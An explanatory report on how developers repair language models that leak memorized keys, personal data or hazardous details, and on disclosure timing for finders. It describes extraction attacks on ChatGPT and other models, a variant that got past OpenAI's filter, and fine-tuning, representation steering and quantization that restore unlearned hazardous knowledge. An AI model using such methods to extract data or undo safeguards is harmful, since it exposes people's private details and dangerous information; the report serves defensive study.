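The issuer has revoked the programmer's key, but her coding assistant still outputs it, and the same extraction flaw may be exposing other keys that nobody has reported. The assistant's developer can start checking its output within hours. Changing the weights takes longer, and training a new model on cleaner data may take months. Checking the output leaves the memorized passage in the model, and the slower repairs often remove less than they appear to.

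### Output filters

The simplest output filter checks the model's text for strings on a list. An engineer can add one reported key to the list in an afternoon, and the entry will almost never block anything else.

To catch memorized passages that nobody has reported, the developer has to compare the model's output with the training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that does this while the model is writing. If the next token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data, the filter rules it out and the model picks another. Searching the full dataset for every token would be far too slow, so they used a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a string it contains but occasionally flags one it doesn't. They indexed only runs that occurred at least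 ten times, so the filter would not have blocked a key copied into three files. For a dataset of about 800 gigabytes, this index took up 1.6 gigabytes, while a complete one would have needed 40.5 gigabytes.

When researchers tested GitHub's Copilot, it had a coarser filter that let users block suggestions overlapping public code by about 150 characters. This threshold makes sense for catching copied code, but a forty-character key is too short to reach it unless the model also reproduces the code around the key.

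The researchers' main finding was that a filter can stop every exact copy and still let near copies through. When they asked for code in a different style, Copilot produced memorized code with small changes that its filter didn't recognize. Sometimes it changed capital letters or spacing, or made a minor error, without being asked for a different style. The researchers' own filter had the same weakness. When it blocked the exact next token, a model often continued with a misspelling or a synonym and then went back to the memorized text. Including near copies as much as doubled the measured rate of memorization, though the researchers warn that their automatic similarity score misses some near copies and flags some text that isn't one.

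Exact matching is adequate for a known credential, because a key with one wrong character doesn't work. It is weak for personal data and hazardous details, because an address with "Street" abbreviated still leads to the same house, and a paraphrased recipe for a poison is as dangerous as the original.

The developer can catch keys that nobody has reported by blocking anything that matches an issuer's format, using the same kind of pattern that issuers supply for scanning public code. Such patterns flag many harmless strings, but these mistakes do little harm in a coding assistant, because it can write a placeholder that serves almost as well as a sample key. Ordinary passwords have no recognizable format, so pattern detection misses them. Phone numbers do have one, but blocking them all would stop a chatbot from giving out useful public numbers, such as a restaurant's.

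A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can recognize a dangerous procedure even when it is reworded. Some developers also run one on the user's request, before the main model answers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that the accuracy of such filters varies. Suppose, for illustration, that a product gives 20 million answers a day, 200 of which contain hazardous details, and that its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would miss 10 dangerous answers and block about 20,000 harmless ones. A stricter classifier would miss fewer dangerous answers but block more harmless ones.

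A filter also needs some record of what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer who removes something from a model might still have to keep information about it elsewhere in the system to recognize it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, saw signs of such a record in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to quote. They infer that Google keeps copies of those books in the systems that run the model, although an index of fingerprints might also work. For a leaked key, the developer can store a hash instead of the key itself. A list of blocked addresses or dangerous procedures is itself sensitive and needs protection.

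### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Blocking a person's name, instead of the private fact about them, can cause new problems. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that users discovered in November 2024 that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. A handful of other names had the same effect. The filter may date from 2023, when an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. OpenAI probably blocked most of the names because of false statements like this one, not memorized text, but a developer could easily respond to a leaked address by blocking the person's name too.

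OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Hundreds or thousands of people may share that name, and a teacher with a David Mayer in the class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Outsiders could also exploit the filter. One prompt engineer stopped a ChatGPT session by putting the name in barely legible type in an image, and a website's owner might stop ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

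The filter didn't apply to OpenAI's programming interface, so other companies' products could still discuss the same people. It also drew attention to the people it was meant to protect, because users soon began compiling a list of blocked names on social media. A developer that wants to hide someone's address should therefore filter the address and its obvious variants, and check every product that runs on the model.

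### Refusal training

A developer can train the model further on examples in which it declines to give private details, or writes a placeholder where a key would go. Refusal training works even on requests that nobody listed in advance, and the developer doesn't have to find the memorized passage first. Preparing the examples and checking that the model still handles ordinary tasks probably takes weeks.

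Training a model to follow instructions makes a memorized passage less likely to come out, but the passage stays in the weights. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a book two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, would reproduce. The base version, which lacked this training, scored as high as 92%, while the instruction-trained version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. After they fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on novels by Haruki Murakami, it scored between 49.7% and 80.3%. It also reproduced text from two French novels, although all the fine-tuning was in English.

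Cooper rejects that measure because it counts matches as short as five words, and the prompts contained detailed plot summaries from which a capable model could assemble short phrases it hadn't memorized. Liu and colleagues also didn't test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches were accidental. They did fine-tune GPT-4o on synthetic stories as a comparison and described the result as "near-zero extraction", but Cooper points out that this model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Their percentages therefore don't measure the share of a book that a model has memorized.

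Cooper accepts that the longest matches are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorized earlier. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the longest passage from any of the three models in the main experiments was more than 460 words. This is strong evidence that refusal training hides memorized text without removing it, although the amount of memorized text is in dispute.

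Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through services OpenAI and Google offer their customers, so people can weaken refusal training without having the weights. Cooper conservatively estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. But that paid for 100 attempts at every excerpt of 81 books, so someone looking for a single passage would spend much less. Refusal training is a reasonable way to keep ordinary users from stumbling on a stranger's details, but it is poor protection against someone looking for them.

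### How unlearning works

Unlearning is an attempt to change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The developer divides the training data into a *forget set* $D_f$ and a *retain set* $D_r$. Let $L(\theta; D)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts the text in $D$. Ordinary training lowers the loss. A basic unlearning method instead looks for weights that achieve

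$$\min_\theta \; -L(\theta; D_f) + \alpha\, L(\theta; D_r).$$

The minus sign raises the loss on the text to forget, while the second term keeps the loss low on the text to retain. $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The loss has no upper limit, so without the second term, training can keep making predictions worse long after the model has forgotten the passage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a test in which a model lost nearly all its usefulness without that term and 18% with it.

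Other methods change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. RMU, one of the best known, trains the model on passages about a dangerous subject so that their representations at a chosen layer move toward a random target. The training also keeps the representations of ordinary text close to what they were. When the dangerous subject comes up, the later layers receive something like noise, and the model's answers become useless.

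An unlearning run is far shorter than the original training, so most of the time probably goes into choosing the data and testing the result. But Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that when a developer repeats unlearning for one removal request after another, the model often gets much worse even on text it should keep. It therefore makes sense to collect reports and handle them in batches, with a filter in place until each batch is processed.

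### What the benchmarks miss

TOFU, one of the three benchmarks researchers mostly use to judge unlearning, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and training a comparison model without them takes little compute. But the model learns these facts only during fine-tuning, from a small and tidy dataset, while a real person's address may have entered the weights from dozens of differently worded pages.

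MUSE, which uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, comes closer to the problem of memorized text. It gives a model the opening of a passage and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original. It also tests how well the model answers questions about the content, whether an outsider could tell that the passage was in the training data, and whether the model has kept its other abilities. A model that does well on the continuation test can still emit the passage in response to a different prompt.

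WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Successful unlearning should lower a model's score toward what it would get by guessing. But choosing an answer is a different task from writing out a procedure, and a low score may mean only that the model has become bad at this kind of question.

None of these benchmarks resembles the programmer's problem, a short random string that does harm even if it appears in one answer out of millions. They also rely mainly on straightforward questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested unlearned models with adversarial questions and questions in other languages, and concluded that good results on ordinary questions don't show that a model will resist attempts to recover the information.

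### How forgotten text comes back

Further training can restore what unlearning seemed to remove. Xu and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model predicted the text it was meant to forget with 78.9% accuracy. One method reduced this to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the settings. A single round of fine-tuning on the same text brought accuracy back to about 77%.

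Someone who already has the forgotten text gains nothing by teaching it to the model again. Any model can also learn a text from scratch, so high accuracy after unlimited retraining is weak evidence that the unlearned model still held the information. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, therefore compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data and gives both the same amount of training. If the unlearned model recovers consistently faster, it probably retained some of the information.

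Experiments with unrelated training data are more worrying, because the attacker doesn't need the forgotten text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. In the same study, altering the model's internal signals as it ran, without changing any weights, returned its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The study concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as refusal training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which relearning recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had removed.

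Newer methods do somewhat better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method under which the forgotten TOFU answers returned more slowly than under three older methods, though it still fell short of retraining. Xu and colleagues found one case in which a model seemed to lose the targeted text permanently without much other damage, but they describe this as exceptionally hard to achieve.

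Compression can also undo unlearning, even when nobody intends it. Companies often quantize a model before deploying it, which means rounding its weights to a few evenly spaced values so that it needs less memory. With $N$ bits per weight, the spacing in a group of weights is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, 4-bit rounding has steps of 0.1. Suppose unlearning changed one weight from 0.312 to 0.318. Both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the change.

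Unlearning usually makes such small changes because larger ones would damage the model's other abilities. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Zhang and colleagues note that three popular benchmarks use rates of at most $10^{-5}$, compared with a peak of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in the original training of Llama 3 8B. When they tested methods that include a term for the text to keep, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit compression.

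*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that many methods still have this weakness, but not all do. The representation-based method in *KUDA* (2026) still suppressed hazardous knowledge after both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, though the model became somewhat less useful overall. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept verbatim recall low on MUSE after 4-bit compression, with scores of 5.79 out of 100 for the news articles and 0.87 for the books. Scores for questions about the content were higher, at 28.80 and 25.48, though even a model that had never seen the texts would answer some correctly.

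After unlearning, a developer can check whether the content has returned by testing the compressed version that customers will use, and by testing again after any later fine-tuning. With these tests, unlearning is a useful extra layer behind a filter for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but it is too fragile to replace the filter.

### Removing data and suppressing output

Some of the confusion about unlearning arises because the word covers two aims. Bogen and colleagues distinguish *removal*, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, from *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress outputs, and the researchers think these methods are more like refusal training than deletion. Suppression may not satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove someone's data from a model.

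Removing content doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing it, either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose training data contained no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but did include personal photographs in which he appeared. The generator could still draw him. A language model might similarly produce a deleted phone number from what it has learned about other numbers, or suggest a person's illness by combining details in the prompt with patterns learned from data about similar people.

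Removal is enough only if the model can't reconstruct the item. A model that never saw the programmer's key won't emit it, because it can't reconstruct forty random characters. But it may produce a phone number by chance, or work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry. When a developer says it has removed something, the finder can ask whether it changed the training data, the weights or only the output.

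### What a repair can give away

Removing a passage from a model can help reveal that passage. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studthe case of an attacker who has both the original model and the corrected one. The two models differ most where the removed data mattered, so comparing them helps the attacker reconstruct it. The researchers made their corrected models by repeating the fine-tuning without the removed passages, which is more thorough than the unlearning methods described above.

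The attacker received the first half of each removed MUSE passage, and only exact reproductions of the rest counted. With Phi-1.5, a small model, the old version alone yielded 10.1% of the passages, and comparing the old and corrected versions yielded 22.4%. With Llama 2 7B, the old version alone yielded 38.4%, and the comparison yielded 43.8%. The corrected versions alone yielded only 0.4% and 1.3%, so the removal had worked, and the danger came from the old version. The comparison added less when the old version had memorized the text thoroughly, because that version already reproduced much of it on its own.

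The attack requires token probabilities from both versions. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, and an attacker may have saved some from an API that reports them. A chatbot that shows only text is probably much harder to attack this way. Software patches carry a similar risk, but users can at least protect themselves by installing them.

Removing the most exposed items can also expose others. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, demonstrated this with image classifiers trained on subsets of a collection of 50,000 small pictures. An attacker could identify 1.5% of the pictures in the training data while wrongly identifying only 1 in 10,000 of those that weren't. After the researchers removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and retrained the models, the attacker's success rate fell to 0.6%. It would have fallen to 0.1% if the exposure of the remaining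 pictures had stayed the same.

Removing 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that a model tends to memorize whatever is unusual compared with the rest of its data, so when the most unusual pictures are removed, it memorizes the next most unusual ones.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that language models, like image classifiers, memorized some people's details after other people's were removed. Adding personal information also increased the memorization of other personal information by as much as 7.5 times. A developer that honors one person's erasure request may therefore expose someone who never made one. After a removal, the developer should repeat its leak tests on the remaining data as well as the reported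 item, because a finder's check that one address has disappeared doesn't show whether the model leaks others.

### Cleaning the data and training again

The most thorough repair is to delete the item and its near copies from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Many researchers call this the "gold standard", though Bogen and colleagues caution that the new model may still infer what the old one remembered. Retraining is often prohibitively expensive because the developer has to discard all the training it has already done. A company will seldom do this over one leaked address. It will more likely clean the data for its next model and keep the old one in service behind a filter for months.

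Some methods organize the original training so that removing an item requires redoing only part of it. A developer has to plan for this before training begins, so these methods can't be applied to a model already trained in the usual way.

Cleaning works best when it covers whole categories of data. The developer can remove contact details, duplicates and any text in the format of a secret key, which prevents leaks that nobody has reported yet. But cleaning doesn't reduce every leak in proportion, as the comparison of the two OLMo models showed.

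Differentially private training sets a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much any single training example can affect the model. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues wrote that it produced worse text and that no leading large model used it. The guarantee is also weaker for text that occurs in many documents, which models memorize most readily. The method may suit a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient letters better than a company that trains on the web.

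### Withdrawing the model

A developer can stop offering the model. This ends every leak from that model on the developer's servers, including leaks nobody has found, and the shutdown itself takes only hours. It also breaks the products that customers have built on the model, so the developer will normally want to give customers weeks or months to switch to another one. In an emergency, it could send their requests to another model in the meantime.

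A developer that switches to another model needs to test it first, because an older model or a successor may have learned from the same web page and could leak the same content. Deployers may also hold licensed copies of the original model, and the developer has to make sure that they stop using those copies too.

Withdrawing a model is out of proportion to the leak of one revoked key or one old phone number. It becomes reasonable when the model reveals hazardous details or many people's private data and the filters keep failing. The developer can sometimes take a smaller step, such as switching off customer fine-tuning if people are using it to extract the text.

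### Open-weight models

None of these repairs reaches a copy somebody has already downloaded. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the filter, because it is a separate program. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* warns that anyone with the weights can reverse unlearning with a little fine-tuning, and may do so by accident while training the model for a harmless task.

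The developer can still publish a corrected version, ask hosting sites to stop distributing the old one, and alert the companies that offer the model to the public, which can add their own filters. This would protect many ordinary users, who reach the model through such a service. It does little against someone who wants the passage and already has a copy of the old version.

Publishing corrected weights also gives an attacker both the old and new models, which Wu and colleagues needed for their comparison. If the correction protects a home address, the developer has to weigh the benefit of people switching to the new version against the risk that a few will study the difference. Announcing which item was removed would make it easier to find, but people can still compare the two versions if the developer replaces the weights without an announcement.

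The best time to act on hazardous details is before release, when no copies of the model are in circulation. Leaving the text out of the training data is safer than unlearning it afterwards, because fine-tuning can't restore a passage the model never stored. After release, a complete remedy exists only for leaked credentials, which can be revoked.

The times in the table are rough estimates, since developers seldom publish how long their repairs take.

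| Remedy | Time | Durability | Where it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match filter | Hours | Lasts until the wording or the product changes | A known credential, until its issuer revokes it |
| Key-pattern filter | Days | Good for recognizable formats | Unreported keys, but not ordinary passwords |
| Classifier | Days to weeks | Needs regular updating; some answers get through | Hazardous details, as a first barrier only |
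| Refusal training | Weeks | Fine-tuning can undo it | Accidental disclosure of personal data |
| Unlearning | Weeks | Fine-tuning or compression may undo it | No type of content on its own; useful behind a filter |
| Cleaning and retraining | Months | Lasting for the deleted text | Credentials, and personal data the model can't infer |
| Withdrawing the model | Hours to months | Lasting on the developer's servers | Any content, if the replacement doesn't emit it |
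| Replacing open weights | Weeks to months | Protects only those who switch | No type of content; old copies remain |

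## How long should a finder wait before publishing?

Most repairs to a model are partial, so a finder can't count on a complete fix before publishing. Many researchers instead wait a fixed period, usually 90 days. A single deadline isn't enough, though, because the finder has to decide separately when to tell the people who can make the leaked item harmless, when to tell the developer about the extraction flaw, and when to tell the public.

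Both private reports should go out quickly. An issuer can revoke a key the day it learns of the leak, but a thief may use the key until then. The report to the developer may take a few days longer, because the finder needs evidence that the model memorized the text. Delay makes sense only for publication, because publication also informs attackers. In the two best-documented disclosures of memorized text, researchers waited 90 days before publishing, with quite different results.

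### The ChatGPT extraction of 2023

On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that certain repetitive prompts made ChatGPT behave strangely. According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, he and his colleagues didn't understand what they had found until July 31, when they compared ChatGPT's output with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and found long passages in both. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30 and published it 90 days later, on November 28. They also sent early drafts to the creators of the open models they had studied.

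The prompts made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and continue text as a raw language model would. With $200 worth of queries, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that someone with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte. ChatGPT had looked unusually safe under an older attack, when only 0.02% of its output matched known web text. The new prompts produced memorized text about 150 times as often.

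The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorized ones in 16.9%. When an output appeared to contain personal details, they were genuine 85.8% of the time. In their accounts of the disclosure, the researchers mention telling the models' developers but not the dozens of people whose details appeared in the outputs.

The researchers knew on July 31 that ChatGPT was outputting training data, and they spent the next 30 days preparing a draft before telling OpenAI. A short message on August 1 would have given the company an extra month without changing the publication date.

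Other people were close to the same discovery. Nasr and colleagues note that several independent researchers came across the underlying behavior in early August. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recall in *Bye Bye Bye* that the file-storage company Dropbox had found a related effect in April and described it publicly that summer. Neither group realized that the strange answers might contain training data, and Dropbox took them for hallucinations. Part of the attack was therefore already public when OpenAI received the draft.

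### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked the prompts. When the paper came out, a reporter tried the attack and ChatGPT refused, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. About a week later, Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reported that ChatGPT was warning users that such requests might break its rules, although OpenAI's terms didn't explicitly prohibit them.

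The block didn't reach every product that used the model. A reporter for The Decoder wrote in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* that he could still trigger the behavior through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A developer's fix may not cover a deployer's product, so finders should test or ask before they publish.

Nasr and colleagues had warned that blocking the prompts would stop one exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. Within weeks, in January 2024, Dropbox engineers confirmed this by using a close variant of the attack to get past OpenAI's filter and extract memorized text from both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues had called publication safe partly because, as far as they knew, their attack worked on only one production model.

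Dropbox reported the gap in OpenAI's filter on January 24. OpenAI asked it to wait 90 days before publishing, confirmed the problem, and had extended the filter by January 29. OpenAI then agreed to early publication, and Dropbox published its account on March 19, 55 days after the report. Dropbox's examples of extracted text came from a software manual and the Book of Genesis, so it could demonstrate the flaw without exposing anyone.

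This sequence is good evidence for publishing. OpenAI had known about the flaw privately for three months but had blocked only a narrow version of the attack. Outsiders found the gap in that fix soon after they could read how the attack worked. But publication could also have helped an attacker find the gap first, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether one did.

Dropbox's own publication is harder to assess. Breitenbach and Wood released a script that searches for effective variants, and warned that the attack also worked on other developers' models. Their post describes an agreement with OpenAI but doesn't mention contacting those developers. The 55-day wait protected OpenAI's customers but may not have helped people who used the other models.

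### The book extraction of 2025

In August 2025, Ahmed and colleagues found that they could extract long passages of books from four commercial models. On September 9 they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results and said they would publish after 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. They reported no acknowledgment from xAI, although they had extracted most of the first Harry Potter novel from its model Grok 3 without trying to bypass the model's safeguards.

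On November 29, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reproduced nearly the whole novel, was no longer available in Claude's chat interface. When the disclosure window ended on December 9, their procedure still worked on some of the systems, and they went ahead with publication.

There is little evidence that the 90-day wait led to any repairs in this case. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but developers routinely replace old models, and the researchers don't claim that their report prompted the withdrawal. They also don't say which systems remained vulnerable, so readers can't tell whether any of the companies fixed the problem.

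Publication was an easy decision because the extracted text came from books. A famous novel is far easier to get from a library or a pirate site than from a chatbot. The researchers needed 258 attempts to get past Claude's safeguards for the Harry Potter novel, and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's. Extra copies may matter to an author or publisher, but they don't put anyone in danger. The case therefore tests how companies respond to a notice and a deadline, but it is little help in deciding how long to wait before publishing a way to extract medical records.

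The public also had a reason to hear the results promptly, because courts were considering whether AI models copy the books in their training data. The judges in two American cases had noted that the plaintiffs lacked compelling evidence of such copying in the models' output. Even so, the researchers released full comparisons of the original and extracted text for only two books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain.

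### The advice to wait 60 to 90 days

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so. None of the 80 papers they surveyed reported any such contact, though some of the researchers may have told a company without mentioning it in the paper.

Lent and colleagues give looser advice for open-weight models, with no separate minimum wait. They say researchers should make a "best-effort" attempt to alert the model's provider or hosting platform, reasoning that many of these models have no active maintainer and that retraining may cost too much. A warning can still help users decide whether to accept the risk or switch models.

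For a model from a small developer, they recommend emailing the creators or opening an issue on the site that hosts the model. Issues on such sites are usually public, so a finder who describes a leak there has already published it. The finder can instead use the issue only to ask for a private contact.

The exception for open-weight models makes more sense for extraction flaws than for leaked items. If no repair is coming, waiting 90 days to describe a general weakness may achieve little. But without a repair, anyone who learns how to extract a diagnosis or a dangerous procedure can keep doing so for as long as copies of the model exist, so a finder who has no reason to wait may still have a strong reason not to publish the method at all.

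Lent and colleagues also encourage researchers to release working code when appropriate. They think a researcher who decides the code is too dangerous to release should ask whether the paper is also too dangerous to publish.

### Does 90 days make sense without a complete fix?

A fixed date prevents endless delay, since a finder who agreed to wait for a complete fix might never publish. Ninety days gives the developer enough time to install a filter, check other products that run on the model, and start training the model to refuse. The period is also familiar, and a finder can apply it equally to competing companies, as Ahmed and colleagues did.

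People outside OpenAI can use the information even if the flaw in ChatGPT is never fixed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn organizations not to train models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. A hospital can act on that warning by keeping patient letters out of a model's training data. In *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications*, Iyer (2023) quotes a policy researcher who took the results as further evidence against treating everything on the public web as fair material for training.

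The case against a 90-day wait is that the number comes from software, where a patch usually ends the danger. Even in software, the 90-day limit is losing favor, and Project Zero plans to reduce its limit to 30 days by 2028. OpenAI took at most five days to close the gap that Dropbox found. If a developer adds a filter in the first week and plans nothing else until its next model, waiting the remaining 12 weeks protects hardly anyone. But if the developer is training a cleaner model that will be ready in eight months, publishing the method on day 90 gives attackers five months to use it.

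The argument for a fixed date is much stronger for disclosing the problem than for disclosing the method that triggers it. On day 90, a finder can safely say that a model emits personal data, how often it does so and what the developer has done about it. That is enough to embarrass a company that has ignored the report. Publishing a prompt that still works would add little pressure while greatly increasing the danger. If the developer is working on a specific repair and has set a date for it, the finder can withhold the method until then and check whether the repair works.

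### A simple model of expected harm

A rough calculation helps to separate the value of waiting from the value of a repair. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let $r$ be the chance on any given day that a hostile person finds the same leak independently, $t$ the number of days the finder stays silent, and $H$ the harm if that person gets the leaked item. The expected harm from silence is about

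$$r \times t \times H.$$

Suppose a stolen key would cause 100 units of harm, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that someone else rediscovers it. If the finder keeps quiet for 90 days while the key still works, the expected harm is $0.001 \times 90 \times 100 = 9$ units. Publishing the extraction method on the first day would raise the expected harm to 50 units if it gave a thief a 50% chance of getting the key before anyone revoked it.

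Telling the key's issuer is far better than relying on either publication date. If the issuer revokes the key after two days, the expected harm is $0.001 \times 2 \times 100 = 0.2$ units, and later publication adds no expected harm from that key. The choice between publishing on day 60 and day 90 then matters only for other secrets that the same flaw could expose.

For personal data and hazardous details, suppose the developer installs a filter on day 30. The filter cuts the daily chance of rediscovery from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance that publication leads to harm from 50% to 5%. Suppose also that the hazardous details, if used, would do 10,000 times as much harm as the key or the address.

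| | Credential | Home address | Hazardous details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if a hostile person gets the item | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm if the finder publishes the method on day 0 | 50 | 50 | 500,000 |
| Expected harm if the finder publishes the method on day 90 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 86,000 |
| Expected harm over 90 days if the finder withholds the method | 0.2 | 3.6 | 36,000 |

For the address, 3 of the 3.6 units in the last row build up before the filter is in place. Reporting the leak a week earlier would probably do more good than any change to the publication date. Publishing the method on day 90 adds another 5 units because the filter is incomplete. The woman who lives at the address may be able to protect herself, but only if somebody tells her, so a private warning shouldn't wait until day 90.

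The hazardous details follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. Each day before the filter is in place adds 1,000 units of harm, which is a reason to contact the developer within hours. Even after the filter is in place, publishing the method causes 50,000 units of harm, and waiting reduces that figure only if the developer improves the safeguards or people stop using the model in the meantime.

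By the same calculation, waiting out a deadline increases the total harm when no repair is coming. Suppose that nobody can revoke the key and the developer does nothing. Silence for 90 days causes 9 units of harm, and full publication at the end still causes about 50, for a total of about 59. Publishing everything on the first day would have caused about 50. Waiting reduces harm only if somebody uses the time to make the item or the method less dangerous. Otherwise, a 90-day wait only postpones the decision about whether to publish the method at all.

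The formula works only while $r \times t$ is small. At a daily chance of 2%, it gives an impossible 180% after 90 days, while the exact chance, $1-(1-r)^t$, is about 84%. The expected harm from staying silent would then be 84 units, more than from publishing immediately. Revocation within two days would still keep the expected harm to about 4 units, so the advice to tell the issuer first holds under very different guesses.

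No finder can measure $r$ directly. In the ChatGPT case, several people found the strange behavior within a few months, but there is no public record that anyone else recognized it as a leak. Someone is therefore more likely to see an odd answer than to exploit it. AI tools that search for flaws probably raise both chances. If a finder sees public posts about the same behavior, or an issuer reports that thieves are already using the keys, a long wait is much harder to justify.

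The model also leaves out the benefits of publication, such as Dropbox's discovery of the gap in OpenAI's filter. Including them would favor publishing the flaw's existence earlier, and the method too once a repair seems solid. It would hardly strengthen the case for publishing the leaked item, such as a stranger's address, because outsiders can test a repair without it.

### Deadlines that bind the developer

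Several laws require companies to report security or safety problems within days, much faster than a 90-day disclosure window. These reports go to government bodies, not to the public, and none of the laws sets a publication date for the finder. Most of the deadlines also start with an attack or a serious injury, whereas a finder usually reports a leak before either has happened.

| Law | Deadline | What the company must report | Would a memorized leak count? |
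|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Possibly, if the product runs on the user's device |
| EU AI Act | Usually 15 days for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Possibly for personal data; otherwise only after serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Critical safety incidents | Almost never |
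| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Almost never |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, a manufacturer's final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers send their reports to a national computer-security team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time.

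The act covers "products with digital elements". According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance that the Commission finalized in 2026 includes apps installed on a phone in this category but generally excludes services used only through a web browser. The act could therefore apply to the same memorized address when a chatbot's app displays it but not when its website does.

The coding assistant that emitted a stranger's key runs as a plug-in on the programmer's computer, so the act probably covers it. The act also covers remote processing that the product needs to work, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. A model on the plug-in maker's own servers seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether the act covers another company's model that the plug-in sends requests to.

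Even then, as Freshfields explains, the manufacturer has to report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. The programmer's accidental discovery of the key wouldn't meet that test, and neither would a researcher's experiment, but evidence that thieves were collecting keys from the assistant might. A severe incident is a broader category, because it includes events that could undermine a product's ability to protect sensitive data. But a lawyer could argue that the act protects only data the product is supposed to keep secret, which doesn't include a passage from the public web.

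The manufacturer's time limit starts when it becomes aware of the exploitation, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer's complaint or a news story can be enough to make it aware. A finder who has evidence of misuse should therefore put that evidence at the top of the report.

From December 11, 2027, Article 13 of the act will also help finders by requiring manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point that users can easily identify. Manufacturers will have to report a vulnerability in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. If a memorized leak counts as a vulnerability and the model counts as a component, a deployer that learns of a leak would have to tell the model's developer. Addleshaw Goddard says this duty doesn't apply if the component no longer has a maintainer, which is true of some open-weight models.

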